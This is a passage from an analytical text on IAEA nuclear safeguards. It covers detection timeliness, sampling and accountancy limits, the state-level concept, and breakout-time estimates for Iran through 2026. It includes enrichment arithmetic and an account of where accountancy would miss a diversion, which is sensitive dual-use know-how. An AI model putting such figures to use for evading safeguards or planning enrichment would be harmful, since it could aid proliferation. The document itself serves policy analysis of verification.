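A state that diverted plutonium metal the day after an inspector left could finish the weapon components seven to ten days later. An inspector who returned after a year would discover the loss far too late to help. The IAEA therefore uses conversion times to decide how soon its inspectors should be able to detect a diversion, and so how often they should visit each plant.

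### Detection times and inspection goals

In its 2001 glossary, the IAEA defined detection time as the longest time that may pass between a diversion and its detection, and wrote that this should roughly equal the conversion time. In 1983, on SAGSI's advice, it had wanted the two times to be of the same order of magnitude, which it took to mean a factor of one to three. A material that a state could convert in ten days might then have a detection time of up to thirty days.

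A timeliness detection goal is the IAEA's target detection time for a whole category of material. As with detection times, the IAEA could allow longer goals for states where it had concluded that there were no undeclared nuclear materials or activities.

| Material | Timeliness goal (2001) | Goal divided by conversion time |
|---|---|---|
| Unirradiated direct-use, as metal | One month | 3 to 4.3 |
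| Unirradiated direct-use, in other forms | One month | 1.4 to 4.3 |
| Irradiated direct-use | Three months | 1 to 3 |
| Indirect-use | One year | 1 to 4 |

The last column counts a month as 30 days. Where the ratio is above 1, a state could finish the components before the inspectors' deadline. The ratio is always above 1 for unirradiated material, and for the other categories it falls to 1 only if the state takes the longest conversion time in the IAEA's range. In 1983 the IAEA was still aiming for two to three weeks for plutonium and highly enriched uranium, so by 2001 it had relaxed the deadline for the materials that a state could convert fastest.

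Each facility also has an inspection goal with a quantity component and a timeliness component. For the quantity component, inspectors aim to rule out a diversion of one SQ over the material balance period, which is the time between two full inventories and is normally a year at most. The timeliness component adds the visits inspectors need in between to conclude that there has been no abrupt diversion.

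Interim visits are the main way to catch a state that takes an SQ all at once. If it takes many small amounts instead, inspectors will detect the loss, if at all, when they balance the plant's accounts at the end of the material balance period. In 2001 the IAEA called a diversion abrupt if a state took one SQ in less than a material balance period. In 2022 it restricted the term to a single action, but allowed it to cover less than one SQ if that amount is a large share of the declared stock. On a literal reading, a diversion spread over two months is no longer abrupt, so it falls outside the timeliness component.

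The chapter on safeguards concepts in the IAEA's 2022 glossary has no entry for the timeliness detection goal and lists none of the three deadlines. The IAEA kept the inspection goal and its timeliness component, and it still uses conversion time to work out what timely detection requires under its Safeguards Criteria. But it redefined detection time, which in 2001 meant the longest delay that the IAEA would tolerate. Detection time is now an estimate of the time available for detecting a step on an acquisition path, for example from the diversion until the state has its metal. For a state with its own safeguards plan, the IAEA can set a target such as a required probability of detecting the loss of one SQ within a given period.

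Under the 2001 rules, the IAEA counted an inspection goal as fully attained once inspectors had done everything the Safeguards Criteria required at the facility and had resolved in good time any anomaly involving one SQ or more. This measured only the inspectors' work at declared sites, not what a state was doing elsewhere. In *How Well Will the IAEA Be Able To Safeguard More Nuclear Materials*, Roberts (2012) finds that the IAEA appeared to have formally met its timeliness goals in Iraq, North Korea, Iran and Libya while all four pursued illegal nuclear activities. Its inspectors uncovered violations only in North Korea. Roberts cautions that the detailed evaluations are not public, but his finding is plausible. In Iraq, for instance, some of the secret work took place at the Tuwaitha nuclear centre, in buildings that inspections did not cover.

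### The time budget

Even a diversion that inspectors detect before the components are finished may be impossible to stop. Inspectors must first confirm that the loss is real, and other governments must then act. The earlier condition, that detection time *D* and response time *R* must together be shorter than the conversion time *C*, therefore gains a confirmation time *V*:

*D* + *V* + *R* < *C*.

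For plutonium metal, *C* is seven to ten days. With monthly visits, *D* can be as long as 30 days, because a state can wait for the inspector to leave before diverting the material. The components would then be ready 20 to 23 days before the next visit, so even an immediate response to the inspector's findings would come too late.

Cochran accepted the IAEA's conversion time for metal and was puzzled that the timeliness goal was so much longer. But he argued that shortening the goal would not solve the problem. Weekly visits would leave at most three days for confirmation and response. Even if an instrument raised an alarm at the moment of diversion, inspectors and governments would have only seven to ten days to confirm it and respond. Cochran doubted that this was enough time for the IAEA's staff to write a report to the Board of Governors and for the Board to report to the Security Council,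 let alone for diplomatic pressure to work.

The IAEA's statute sets no fixed deadline for a state to correct a breach of its safeguards agreement. If the Board finds a breach, it must report it to the Security Council and call on the state to correct it. If the state fails to do so within "a reasonable time", the Board may cut off assistance or suspend the state's membership rights.

Some past safeguards problems have lasted years. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, Pakistan became able to make fuel for one of its inspected reactors in the early 1980s, and the IAEA could no longer rule out a diversion there. Pakistan took two years to allow the extra equipment and procedures that the IAEA needed. The IAEA never claimed that Pakistan had diverted anything. In 2004, according to Roberts, South Korea disclosed that it had failed to report material used in enrichment experiments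 as recently as 2000. The IAEA's Board noted "serious concern" but did not refer the case to the Security Council.

Neither case involved a known diversion of weapon-usable metal, and governments might respond much faster to one. But they might also have to act on weaker evidence. Roberts points out that the IAEA often depends on secret intelligence from its member states, which the accused government can dismiss as politically motivated. Iran did this in 2011, which delayed the international response.

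For irradiated and indirect-use material, the timing is better but still tight. Even if the state took the longest conversion time in the IAEA's range, inspectors might detect the diversion just as the state finished converting the material, leaving no time to confirm the finding or respond.

### Why inspectors do not count everything every week

The obvious remedy is to inspect more often. This mostly takes more money and staff at a store of sealed containers, but it can also stop production at a plant that processes powders or liquids.

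The IAEA explained in 1983 that a proper inventory at such a plant means shutting down the process, cleaning out the equipment and, ideally, turning the material into a form that inspectors can measure accurately. This often takes more than seven to ten days, so if the IAEA required a complete inventory every seven to ten days, the plant would never produce anything. The practical maximum was four inventories a year, and most operators were reluctant to accept more than one or two.

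Full inventories can therefore detect a diversion within three months to a year, which is fast enough for natural and low-enriched uranium but not for plutonium. The IAEA tracks material moving through a plant with frequent partial inventories, which disturb production less, and keeps inspectors permanently on site at some larger plants. It uses seals and cameras for material that stays in place. In 1983 its automatic cameras photographed spent-fuel ponds at short intervals, and inspectors reviewed the film every two to three months, just often enough to meet the three-month goal.

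Budgets also limit how often the IAEA can inspect. According to Roberts, the number of SQs under safeguards grew fivefold between 1987 and 2010, while the number of days inspectors worked stayed roughly constant. The IAEA carried out 1,750 inspections in 2010 and had 1,125 facilities under safeguards in 2012, or about one and a half inspections per facility a year. A plant with a monthly goal needs about twelve inspections a year, but many facilities hold only material with a three-month or one-year goal, so the average does not show that the IAEA was missing its deadlines. However, Cochran reports that tight budgets and resistance from member states kept inspections less frequent than the goals required.

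### How many items to check

Inspectors who arrive on time still have to decide how much to measure. Suppose a store holds *N* cans of plutonium, and a state would have to falsify *d* of them to hide the loss of one SQ. An inspector checks *n* cans at random. The diversion goes unnoticed only if all *d* falsified cans are among those that the inspector leaves alone. Each can has a chance of 1 − *n*/*N* of being left alone, so the chance of missing all of them is about (1 − *n*/*N*)^*d*. If β is the highest chance of a miss that the IAEA will accept, setting the two equal and solving for *n* gives

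*n* = *N*(1 − β^(1/*d*)).

The formula is approximate because it treats the cans as independent, but it only slightly overstates the number of checks needed. For the earlier store of 100 containers, it gives about 21 checks for a 90 per cent chance of detection, compared with 20 from the exact calculation.

The answer depends on the size of the cans. To hide the loss of 8 kilograms, a state would have to falsify four cans of 2 kilograms or sixteen cans of half a kilogram. For a store of 1,000 cans, the formula gives these numbers of checks:

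| Chance of detection (1 − β) | Cans of 2 kg (*d* = 4) | Cans of 0.5 kg (*d* = 16) |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 527 | 171 |
| 90% | 438 | 134 |
| 50% | 159 | 42 |
| 20% | 54 | 14 |

*Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?* (Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman, 2014) attributes the target detection probability of 90 to 95 per cent to SAGSI. The IAEA has not used such a high probability for every check. Its 2001 glossary gives two standard levels for planning samples, 90 per cent ("high") and 20 per cent ("low"). For checks of fresh fuel, the 2022 edition gives the example of a 50 per cent chance of finding gross defects, such as an empty container.

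The store of half-kilogram cans in the table needs fewer checks only because it contains a quarter as much plutonium. If the same two tonnes were in half-kilogram cans, inspectors would have to check about 536 of the 4,000 cans, compared with 438 checks for the larger cans. The formula shows that the share of cans to check does not depend on the size of the store. With 2-kilogram cans and a 90 per cent target, the share is about 44 per cent, so if a state doubles its stock, inspectors have to check twice as many cans to detect the loss of the same 8 kilograms.

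Repeating a weak check can make up for its low chance of detection, but only slowly. Suppose inspectors visit every month, take a fresh random sample each time and have a 20 per cent chance of noticing the loss of one SQ. If the falsified cans stay in place, the chance that inspectors find at least one within a year is 1 − 0.8^12, or about 93 per cent. That would almost be enough if only the quantity component mattered. But the first visit has an 80 per cent chance of missing the loss, and for metal even that visit may be too late.

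These calculations assume that anyone who checks a falsified can will notice the falsification. This is realistic for an empty can but less so for one that is only slightly short of material, because detecting a small shortfall requires a precise measurement.

### What measurement cannot detect

At a reprocessing plant, the plutonium is mostly in solution and there are few cans to count, so inspectors have to rely on the material unaccounted for. This figure is almost never zero, even when the operator is honest. Kuperman and colleagues attribute it to material stuck in the equipment, hard-to-measure scrap and waste, inaccurate estimates and incompetent operators, as well as to diversion and theft. Operators may have to dismantle and clean the equipment to find the cause.

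Cochran puts the usual accounting difference at a reprocessing plant at 0.5 to 1 per cent of the plutonium that passes through it. About 1 per cent of spent fuel from an ordinary power reactor is plutonium, so a plant reprocessing 800 tonnes of fuel a year handles about 8 tonnes of plutonium. The accounting difference would be 40 to 80 kilograms a year, or 5 to 10 SQs. Cochran concludes that a state with such a plant could divert one SQ in about a month without detection.

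Inspectors could not reliably detect even a loss of 80 kilograms. If measurement errors follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, inspectors can keep false alarms down to 5 per cent by raising an alarm only when the shortfall exceeds about 1.64σ. For a real loss to have a 95 per cent chance of crossing that threshold, it must be another 1.64σ larger, or about 3.3σ in all. For an 800-tonne plant with an uncertainty of 1 per cent, Kuperman and colleagues give the smallest reliably detectable loss as 246 kilograms of plutonium, more than 30 SQs. This corresponds to a σ of about 75 kilograms.

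With the same σ, the chance of an alarm would be about 6 per cent if a single SQ were lost and 5 per cent if nothing were missing. Inspectors could therefore learn almost nothing from an alarm about whether 8 kilograms was missing. A lower threshold could backfire. Kuperman and colleagues warn that operators who hear too many false alarms may start to ignore them or even switch off the equipment.

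The IAEA dealt with the problem by adopting a looser target, the accountancy verification goal, based on what its instruments could realistically detect. Kuperman and colleagues object that the agency lowered the standard until existing safeguards could meet it. The IAEA had argued in 1983 that setting a target nobody could achieve would be unreasonable. That is a fair defence of the inspectors, who are limited by their instruments, but even when they meet the looser target at a large plant, they still cannot conclude from the accounts that nobody has taken an SQ.

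The Office of Technology Assessment was somewhat more optimistic about smaller plants. It thought that conventional accountancy could not reliably detect the loss of one bomb's worth of plutonium a year at plants reprocessing much more than 100 tonnes of fuel annually. With an uncertainty of 1 per cent, even a plant reprocessing 80 tonnes a year would fail this test, so the Office was presumably assuming more accurate measurements. It was more critical of how the IAEA was preparing for the large plant then under construction at Rokkasho in Japan, saying that the agency had not shown that it could safeguard such a plant and had not considered that it might be unable to.

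Balancing the accounts more often would make smaller losses detectable. In a week, an 800-tonne plant handles about 150 kilograms of plutonium, so a 1 per cent measurement error is 1.5 kilograms. If there were no other errors, the smallest reliably detectable loss would be about 5 kilograms, which is less than one SQ. Kuperman and colleagues, citing Marvin Miller's 1990 study, likewise report that weekly inventories could detect an abrupt diversion of one SQ. But taking inventory at a large plant takes about a week. The alternative is near-real-time accountancy, in which instruments estimate the material inside the equipment while the plant keeps running, but these estimates have their own errors.

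Frequent balances are also much less effective at detecting a protracted diversion. Diverting 8 kilograms evenly over a year means taking about 150 grams a week, a tenth of the uncertainty in each weekly balance. Inspectors can add up the weekly results and look for a trend, but an instrument that always reads slightly high or low would also produce one.

Kuperman and colleagues saw little sign that better measurement would solve the problem at larger plants. In 2001 the IAEA expected an uncertainty of 1 per cent for a reprocessing plant, the same figure Miller had reported eleven years earlier.

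### The case for withholding some materials

INFCIRC/153 requires "timely detection" but does not specify what other governments should still be able to do when they learn of a diversion. The IAEA tied the phrase to conversion time, so it counts a detection as timely if it comes around when the components would be ready. Critics usually speak of "timely warning" instead, meaning a warning early enough to stop the state from making a weapon.

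The critics' demand is older than the IAEA. The Acheson–Lilienthal plan, an American proposal of 1945–46 for the international control of atomic energy, required "early, unambiguous and reliable signals" that a nation was taking steps towards atomic warfare. It would also have placed the most sensitive plants under international control and operation. The NPT left such plants under national control, which greatly shortened the warning time.

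Cochran argues that if inspections cannot give enough warning for some materials, states without nuclear weapons should not have those materials. He would forbid such a state to hold one SQ of unirradiated direct-use material, as metal or as a compound. He would also forbid reprocessing plants of pilot scale or larger, research on reprocessing, and all enrichment plants, because even meeting the one-year goal for low-enriched uranium would probably not give timely warning.

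His argument about metal is hard to rebut on its own terms. However good the inspections were, *D* and *V* could not fall below zero, so governments would have at most seven to ten days to respond. Better inspections can shorten *D*, but only removing the material can lengthen *C*. The argument holds even if inspectors miss nothing. The Office of Technology Assessment points out that safeguards cannot stop a state from lawfully accumulating weapon-usable material and then withdrawing from safeguards to make weapons. The NPT requires three months' notice of withdrawal, but in January 2003 North Korea announced that it was leaving with immediate effect.

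His case against enrichment plants is weaker as an argument about time, because it depends mainly on the fear that a declared plant could provide cover for a small hidden one. A ban on declared plants would not stop a state from building a hidden plant, but it would make suspicious purchases of parts and materials easier to recognise, since the state would have no lawful reason to buy them.

Any such ban would be hard to negotiate. Article IV of the NPT recognises the right of all parties to develop peaceful nuclear energy without discrimination, and many governments understand this to include enrichment and reprocessing. By 2012, 18 civilian enrichment plants were operating in 11 countries, according to Kuperman and colleagues, although some of these countries were nuclear-weapon states and would be exempt. A ban would also take away the fuel supply that some countries had built to avoid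 depending on others.

### Deterrence, surveillance and surprise

The IAEA's main reply is that safeguards are supposed to deter diversion as well as detect it. In 1983 it argued that an abrupt diversion was even less likely than a protracted one. It found it difficult to see what a state would gain by suddenly taking several SQs, knowing that inspectors would discover the loss by the next inventory.

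Suppose a government values a weapon at *G*, and discovery would mean losing the weapon and suffering a further penalty *L*. If the chance of discovery is *p*, the government expects to lose more than it gains when *pL* > (1 − *p*)*G*. A penalty worth just over a ninth of the weapon is therefore enough to deter it when the chance of discovery is 90 per cent, but the penalty has to be worth more than four times as much as the weapon when the chance is 20 per cent.

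If inspectors discover the diversion only after the state has finished its weapon, the state may keep the weapon and suffer only the penalty. Deterrence then requires *pL* > *G*, so even certain discovery deters the state only if the penalty outweighs the value of the weapon. Late detection can still deter, but the threatened penalty has to be much larger than with timely detection.

Nobody can measure *G* or *L* for a foreign government. Roberts wants governments to agree on penalties before any state is under suspicion, but the IAEA observed in 1983 that states were very reluctant to do this.

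Seals and cameras address this more directly, because they can shorten the detection time without extra inventories. Some states let the IAEA receive data from its instruments remotely. If a camera in a plutonium store sent its pictures at once, inspectors might notice a removal within a day instead of a month. That would satisfy *D* < *C* even for metal and leave about a week for confirmation and response, which Cochran would still consider too little.

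Surveillance is also limited in reprocessing plants. Kuperman and colleagues note that many parts of a plant have too many pipes, valves, pumps and tanks for cameras or seals to monitor. The Office of Technology Assessment is more favourable, arguing that judging safeguards only by measurement precision underestimates the whole system, because surveillance and checks on a plant's design rule out some diversions and make others less likely. The critics' figure of 30 SQs is therefore a limit for accountancy alone, and the limit for the whole system is lower by an unknown amount.

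If the IAEA inspects on a fixed monthly schedule, a state can divert material just after an inspector leaves and face no chance of a visit in the next seven or ten days. If the inspections are unannounced and occur at random times, still averaging one a month, the chance of at least one visit within *t* days of a diversion is 1 − e^(−*t*/30), or about 21 per cent for seven days and 28 per cent for ten. Unannounced inspections therefore give some chance of timely detection without more visits, though a visit on the ninth day would leave little time to respond.

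Inspectors visiting at random would have to come every three days on average, or about 120 times a year, to have a 90 per cent chance of arriving within seven days of a diversion. With an average of one random visit a month, there is a 14 per cent chance that no inspector comes in the two months after a diversion. Roberts warns that randomised inspections can open a window for diversion if they do not fall within the timeliness deadline. Combining a few fixed visits with random ones would limit the gaps between inspections while keeping some of the surprise.

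The IAEA has used surprise inspections at centrifuge enrichment plants for decades. In the early 1980s, six countries with an interest in the technology designed an approach that let inspectors enter the centrifuge halls between routine visits. Miller, whom Cochran quotes, explains that the countries wanted to protect the design of the machines while deterring operators from secretly making highly enriched uranium between scheduled inspections. Kuperman and colleagues cite a 2009 proposal by the International Panel on Fissile Materials, a group of independent experts, to use random inspections at short notice instead of permanent inspectors at reprocessing and other commercial plants. The proposal was for a future treaty banning the production of material for weapons. To reduce the cost, the panel accepted looser deadlines and moderately higher measurement uncertainty.

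## Breakout time: estimating the interval for one state

The IAEA's deadlines of one month, three months and one year depend on the material and are the same for every state. They apply only to material that the IAEA knows about. In 1991 inspectors discovered that Iraq had been trying to enrich uranium at plants it had never declared. No deadline for checking declared material would have exposed those plants. The IAEA responded by looking at each state's nuclear activities as a whole. Governments worried about Iran also came to rely on breakout time, an estimate made specifically for that country.

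### Iraq's two routes

Iraq's declared stock included highly enriched fuel that France and the Soviet Union had supplied for research reactors at Tuwaitha. Inspectors checked this fuel and found it in place. Meanwhile Iraq was building plants for electromagnetic isotope separation, an enrichment method that the United States had used in the Second World War and then given up as inefficient.

After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq also began a crash programme to recover highly enriched uranium from its declared fuel, but the bombing of January 1991 cut the programme short. The timeliness goals were meant to catch this kind of diversion. Iraq had also been pursuing an undeclared route, for which the IAEA had set itself no deadlines.

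The IAEA already had the legal authority to look further. A comprehensive safeguards agreement, which the NPT requires of states without nuclear weapons, covers all nuclear material in all of a state's peaceful activities. In 1992 the Board of Governors reaffirmed the IAEA's right to ensure that all of this material was under safeguards.

The Additional Protocol of 1997 was designed to give the IAEA the information and access it had lacked. A state with a protocol reports its uranium mines, its fuel-cycle research even if this involves no nuclear material, its manufacture and export of certain equipment, and its nuclear plans for the next ten years. To hide an enrichment programme on Iraq's scale, the state would have to keep several of these reports consistent with one another and with what other countries say they have sold to it.

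### The state-level concept

If a state has both agreements and the IAEA finds no sign of diversion or of undeclared material or activities, the IAEA can draw the "broader conclusion" that all of the state's nuclear material has remained in peaceful activities. It reviews the conclusion every year. The IAEA first drew one in 1999, and in 2001 it began using inspection plans tailored to individual states, known as state-level approaches. According to the IAEA's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014), 53 states with the broader conclusion had such a plan by then, generally with fewer or less intensive routine inspections.

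Since 2004 the IAEA has called the general idea the state-level concept. It starts from the same three objectives for every state with a comprehensive safeguards agreement: to detect diversion of declared material, undeclared production at declared plants, and undeclared material or activities anywhere in the state. Analysts then identify each state's technically plausible acquisition paths and set an objective for detecting each step.

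One of the IAEA's examples is a state with a declared uranium conversion plant and a declared research reactor. The state might divert uranium from the plant, make it into targets at a secret site, irradiate them in the reactor and secretly separate the plutonium. Inspectors can have a good chance of catching the state even if they would probably miss any given step. For illustration, if each of the four steps had an independent 30 per cent chance of detection, the chance of detecting at least one would be 1 − 0.7^4, or about 76 per cent. But detecting an early step is worth more, because a state caught only at the last step would be close to having its plutonium.

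The IAEA had done similar analyses for each type of plant in the 1980s, but its Safeguards Criteria listed only the resulting inspection activities, not what each was supposed to detect. The IAEA says that inspectors therefore concentrated on completing the list. It wanted its new plans to give inspectors more freedom to choose between measures that served the same purpose.

The older deadlines remained in use, especially for states without the broader conclusion. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) calls them "performance targets" and applies the one-month goal to Iran's highly enriched uranium.

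### Six factors and the charge of discrimination

The IAEA uses six factors to adapt its inspections to a state and describes the list as exhaustive.

| State-specific factor | Examples of what the IAEA considers |
|---|---|
| Safeguards agreement and conclusion | Whether the state has the broader conclusion |
| Fuel cycle and technical capabilities | Whether it could build its own enrichment or reprocessing plants |
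| National or regional accounting system | Whether the authorities carry out their own inspections |
| Measures the IAEA can use there | Whether instruments can send their data to headquarters |
| Cooperation | How quickly the state answers questions and issues visas |
| The IAEA's experience in the state | Unresolved anomalies, or power cuts that affect equipment |

At the Board's September 2013 meetings, several governments questioned the concept and asked for clarification. Russia was its most prominent critic. Critics feared that two states with the same material might face different inspections because of an assessment neither could see, and that intelligence from a rival government might influence that assessment.

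The IAEA replied that it would follow the same procedures for all states with the same type of agreement. It said the six factors were objective and factual, and excluded political considerations. It promised to consult each state about its plan, and said the concept gave inspectors no new legal rights.

This is a good answer to the charge of discrimination. Under the 1972 template for safeguards agreements, the IAEA already had to consider the characteristics of a state's fuel cycle when planning inspections, so identical treatment was never the rule. A state with a reprocessing plant has more paths to a weapon than one with a single small reactor, and inspecting both equally would waste effort.

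The answer on opacity is weaker. A state-level approach is an internal IAEA document, unlike the uniform deadlines, which were crude but public. Other governments therefore cannot check whether the agency has applied its factors consistently. Some of the factors also require judgement. An official can count the days a state takes to issue a visa, but has to decide how much a slow reply to a question should matter.

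### What breakout time measures

Breakout time is the time a particular state would need to produce enough weapon-grade material for one weapon, using its present stocks and plants. It ends once the state has the weapon-grade uranium or plutonium, whereas conversion time runs until that material has been made into weapon components. For uranium, enrichment takes up most of the breakout time.

Breakout time and conversion time overlap for low-enriched uranium, because the IAEA's conversion time of three to twelve months already includes enrichment at a plant of unstated size. A breakout estimate replaces that enrichment step with a calculation for the plants a state actually has. The estimated time until the state has weapon components is then the breakout time plus only the one to three weeks that the IAEA allows for unirradiated compounds.

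The scenario is also different. In an analysis that Cochran quotes, Marvin Miller distinguishes three risks with centrifuge plants: secret misuse of a declared plant, a hidden plant, and breakout, in which a state takes over its declared plant and reconfigures it to make weapon-grade uranium. A state that breaks out has largely given up on secrecy. If inspectors visit often, they should notice quickly, leaving most of the breakout time to confirm the finding and respond. This is why governments negotiating limits care so much about breakout time.

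### Why a stock of low-enriched uranium matters

Engineers measure enrichment in separative work units (SWU), which take into account both how much uranium a plant processes and how far it separates the isotopes. If *W* is the work that remains, *S* is the plant's capacity per year and *r* is the time needed to reconfigure the plant, the breakout time *B* in years is

*B* = *r* + *W*/*S*.

Suppose a state wants 25 kilograms of uranium enriched to 93.5 per cent, and its plant leaves 0.25 per cent uranium-235 in the depleted uranium. Starting from natural uranium, this takes about 5,420 SWU. Starting from uranium enriched to 4 per cent, it takes about 1,800. A plant with a capacity of 5,000 SWU a year would need 396 days in the first case and 131 in the second, plus the time for reconfiguration. (Producing a full SQ, which counts only the uranium-235, would take about 7 per cent longer.)

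A state has done two-thirds of the work at only 4 per cent because enrichment consists of removing uranium-238, and most of it is gone by then. Natural uranium contains about 140 atoms of uranium-238 for every atom of uranium-235, while uranium enriched to 4 per cent contains only 24.

| Starting enrichment | Uranium-238 atoms per uranium-235 atom | Share of the work already done |
|---|---|---|
| Natural (0.7%) | 140 | 0% |
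| 4% | 24 | 67% |
| 20% | 4 | 91% |
| 60% | 0.7 | 97% |

A permitted stock of reactor fuel can therefore shorten the breakout time far more than one would expect from its enrichment. The stock does not have to be large. The state in the example needs about 620 kilograms of uranium at 4 per cent, a third of one SQ of low-enriched uranium. Cochran notes that one SQ of low-enriched uranium at 20 per cent could yield about 80 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium, or three SQs of highly enriched uranium.

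The one-year goal for indirect-use material would be much too long for the state with the 4 per cent stock. Inspectors who came once a year could arrive more than seven months after the state had finished enriching.

Estimates of this kind depend on the accuracy of their inputs. According to Miller's analysis, the IAEA could not verify an operator's statement of a centrifuge plant's capacity in 2005, so *S* depended partly on trusting the operator. The result also depends on how much uranium a weapon requires. If Cochran and Paine are right that 3 kilograms of uranium-235 should count as significant, the estimate falls from 396 days to about seven weeks.

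Breakout time also leaves out plants that nobody knows about. Miller estimated that a centrifuge plant of 5,000 SWU a year would probably occupy about 500 square metres and use less than 100 kilowatts. Such a plant is much harder to find than a gaseous diffusion plant. A long breakout time at declared plants is therefore reassuring only if inspectors can be fairly confident that there are no others.

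### How the 2015 agreement reached one year

Iran concluded the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action on 14 July 2015 with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. The Obama administration estimated that Iran's breakout time before the agreement was two to three months, and said the new limits would keep it at a year or more for at least ten years.

Three limits on uranium did the most to lengthen Iran's breakout time. Iran could enrich with no more than 5,060 centrifuges, all of them IR-1s, its oldest type. It could hold no more than 300 kilograms of low-enriched uranium hexafluoride, the compound that centrifuges process. That amount contains about 203 kilograms of uranium. Iran also could not enrich above 3.67 per cent.

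A rough calculation shows how the limits combine. It assumes that an IR-1 performs about 0.9 SWU a year and otherwise uses the assumptions of the earlier example. It ignores reconfiguration and any machines that Iran might bring back from storage.

| Centrifuges enriching | Uranium available | Time to 25 kg at 93.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 (roughly the number before the agreement) | As much as needed at 3.67% | 77 days |
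| 5,060 | As much as needed at 3.67% | 153 days |
| 5,060 | 203 kg at 3.67%, then natural uranium | 351 days |
| 5,060 | 203 kg at 20% | 41 days |

The first result matches the official estimate of two to three months, and the third is close to a year. Halving the number of centrifuges adds only about two and a half months. Limiting the stock adds more than six, because Iran would have to start again from natural uranium once it had used up its 203 kilograms. The agreement also needed a limit on enrichment, because the same small stock at 20 per cent would have cut the breakout time to about six weeks (last row).

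The calculation assumes that Iran has no other centrifuges, so the agreement also let the IAEA monitor the places where Iran made centrifuge parts. Iran provisionally applied the Additional Protocol from January 2016. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) puts the cost of applying the protocol and monitoring the agreement at €10.4 million a year.

### From one year to a few weeks

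On 8 May 2018 President Trump announced that the United States was leaving the agreement. A year later Iran began to abandon its commitments step by step, and in February 2021 it stopped implementing them altogether, including the Additional Protocol. In July 2024 the US Secretary of State, Antony Blinken, said that Iran's breakout time was probably one or two weeks.

By June 2025 Iran had installed more than 20,000 centrifuges at three declared plants, many of them more advanced than the IR-1. The IAEA estimated that it held 9,874.9 kilograms of enriched uranium on 13 June, nearly fifty times the agreed limit. Of this, 440.9 kilograms was enriched to as much as 60 per cent. At exactly 60 per cent it would contain about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or 10.6 SQs. Iran had added 32.3 kilograms of this material, more than three-quarters of an SQ, since mid-May.

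Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, said the stock could allow Iran to build as many as ten bombs if it decided to, but that this did not mean Iran had a weapon (Los Angeles Times, *U.N. watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile*, 2025). His figure is close to the number of SQs in the stock, which is only a rough guide to the number of weapons. Iran says its programme is peaceful.

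Inspectors had verified 432.9 of the 440.9 kilograms of uranium, and the remaining 8 kilograms contained at most a fifth of an SQ of uranium-235. The IAEA knew much less about Iran's centrifuges. Iran ended the monitoring of centrifuge production in February 2021 and removed the IAEA's surveillance equipment in June 2022. Inspectors could still count the machines at declared plants, but the IAEA concluded that it would never be able to work out how many Iran had made in total. Anyone estimating Iran's breakout time therefore had a good figure for the uranium stock but an increasingly doubtful one for enrichment capacity.

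Detection had a mixed record too. Iran enriched to 60 per cent at declared plants, and the IAEA's member states could follow the growing stock in its quarterly reports. Undeclared activities were harder to track. On 31 May 2025 Grossi reported that the IAEA still had questions about nuclear material and activities at several places that Iran had not declared. On 12 June the Board found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement.

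The clearest failure before June 2025 was in how governments responded. They had years of reliable warning that the one-year margin was disappearing. The agreement allowed the European parties to restore United Nations sanctions, but they did not do so until September 2025, more than six years after Iran began to drop its commitments. Their position was awkward because the United States had left the agreement first and the NPT itself does not forbid enrichment to 60 per cent under safeguards. Better inspections would not have solved that problem. Governments could judge from the short breakout time how urgent a decision was, but they still had to agree on what to do.

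### After the strikes

Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, the day after the Board's finding, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June. The IAEA stopped its inspections when the attacks began and withdrew all its inspectors by the end of the month. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation.

The attacks badly damaged Iran's enrichment plants, which may have lengthened its breakout time, but they also ended the measurements needed to estimate it. Iran's foreign minister wrote to Grossi on 13 June that Iran would take "special measures" to protect its nuclear equipment and materials. Grossi answered that Iran had to declare any transfer of nuclear material from a safeguarded site. The day before the attack, Iran had told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June but had to cancel. In November 2025 the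 IAEA still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held any nuclear material.

Inspectors lost what they call continuity of knowledge. Seals, cameras and regular visits let them connect today's inventory with the last one they verified. Once that continuity is lost, they have to find and measure the material again, because they cannot tell from an old figure whether some of it has gone. Under the IAEA's one-month goal, its check of the highly enriched uranium was overdue by the end of July 2025.

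Inspectors regained some access for a time. In September 2025 Grossi and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, agreed in Cairo on inspection procedures, and inspectors visited several undamaged sites. Iran declared the arrangement void on 20 November, according to the text of an IAEA report in Tabnak's Persian-language news article *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026). PBS's *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* reports that Iran called normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable" in a letter dated 2 February 2026.

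A second war began on 28 February 2026, and attacks again hit nuclear sites. Intense fighting wound down in April, but the inspectors did not return to the damaged plants. In September the Board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in twenty years, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*. The referral came fifteen months after the Board found Iran non-compliant, whereas Israel had attacked one day after that finding, so this case does not give planners a single figure for response time.

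Iran and the IAEA disagree about who is responsible for the lost knowledge. Reza Najafi, Iran's ambassador to the international organisations in Vienna, told the Board that the attacks had caused it and that critics were blaming the victim, according to Mehr News Agency's *Iran rules out IAEA inspection amid continued US threats*. The IAEA accepts that the attacks created an unprecedented situation, but says Iran's safeguards agreement remains in force. Najafi is right that the attacks caused the initial loss, since inspectors left because of the bombing. Iran has since prolonged it by refusing to report on the material or open the damaged sites, although a second war gave Iran more reason to fear that information about its sites would help an attacker.

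On 13 November 2026 Grossi reported that the IAEA could not conclude that no declared material in Iran had been diverted. Inspectors had visited only the Bushehr power plant, in September. According to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*, the IAEA could not verify the location or condition of the 440.9 kilograms, or find out what had happened to another 8,599.6 kilograms of less enriched uranium. The IAEA can no longer tell whether Iran has diverted material, which for a safeguards system is a failure of both measurement and detection.

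In October 2026 Grossi said that he had seen no sign of Iran trying to repair or rebuild its damaged nuclear facilities, as Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين* reports. Satellites can show whether anyone is rebuilding a known site, but they are much less likely to reveal a small plant inside an ordinary building.

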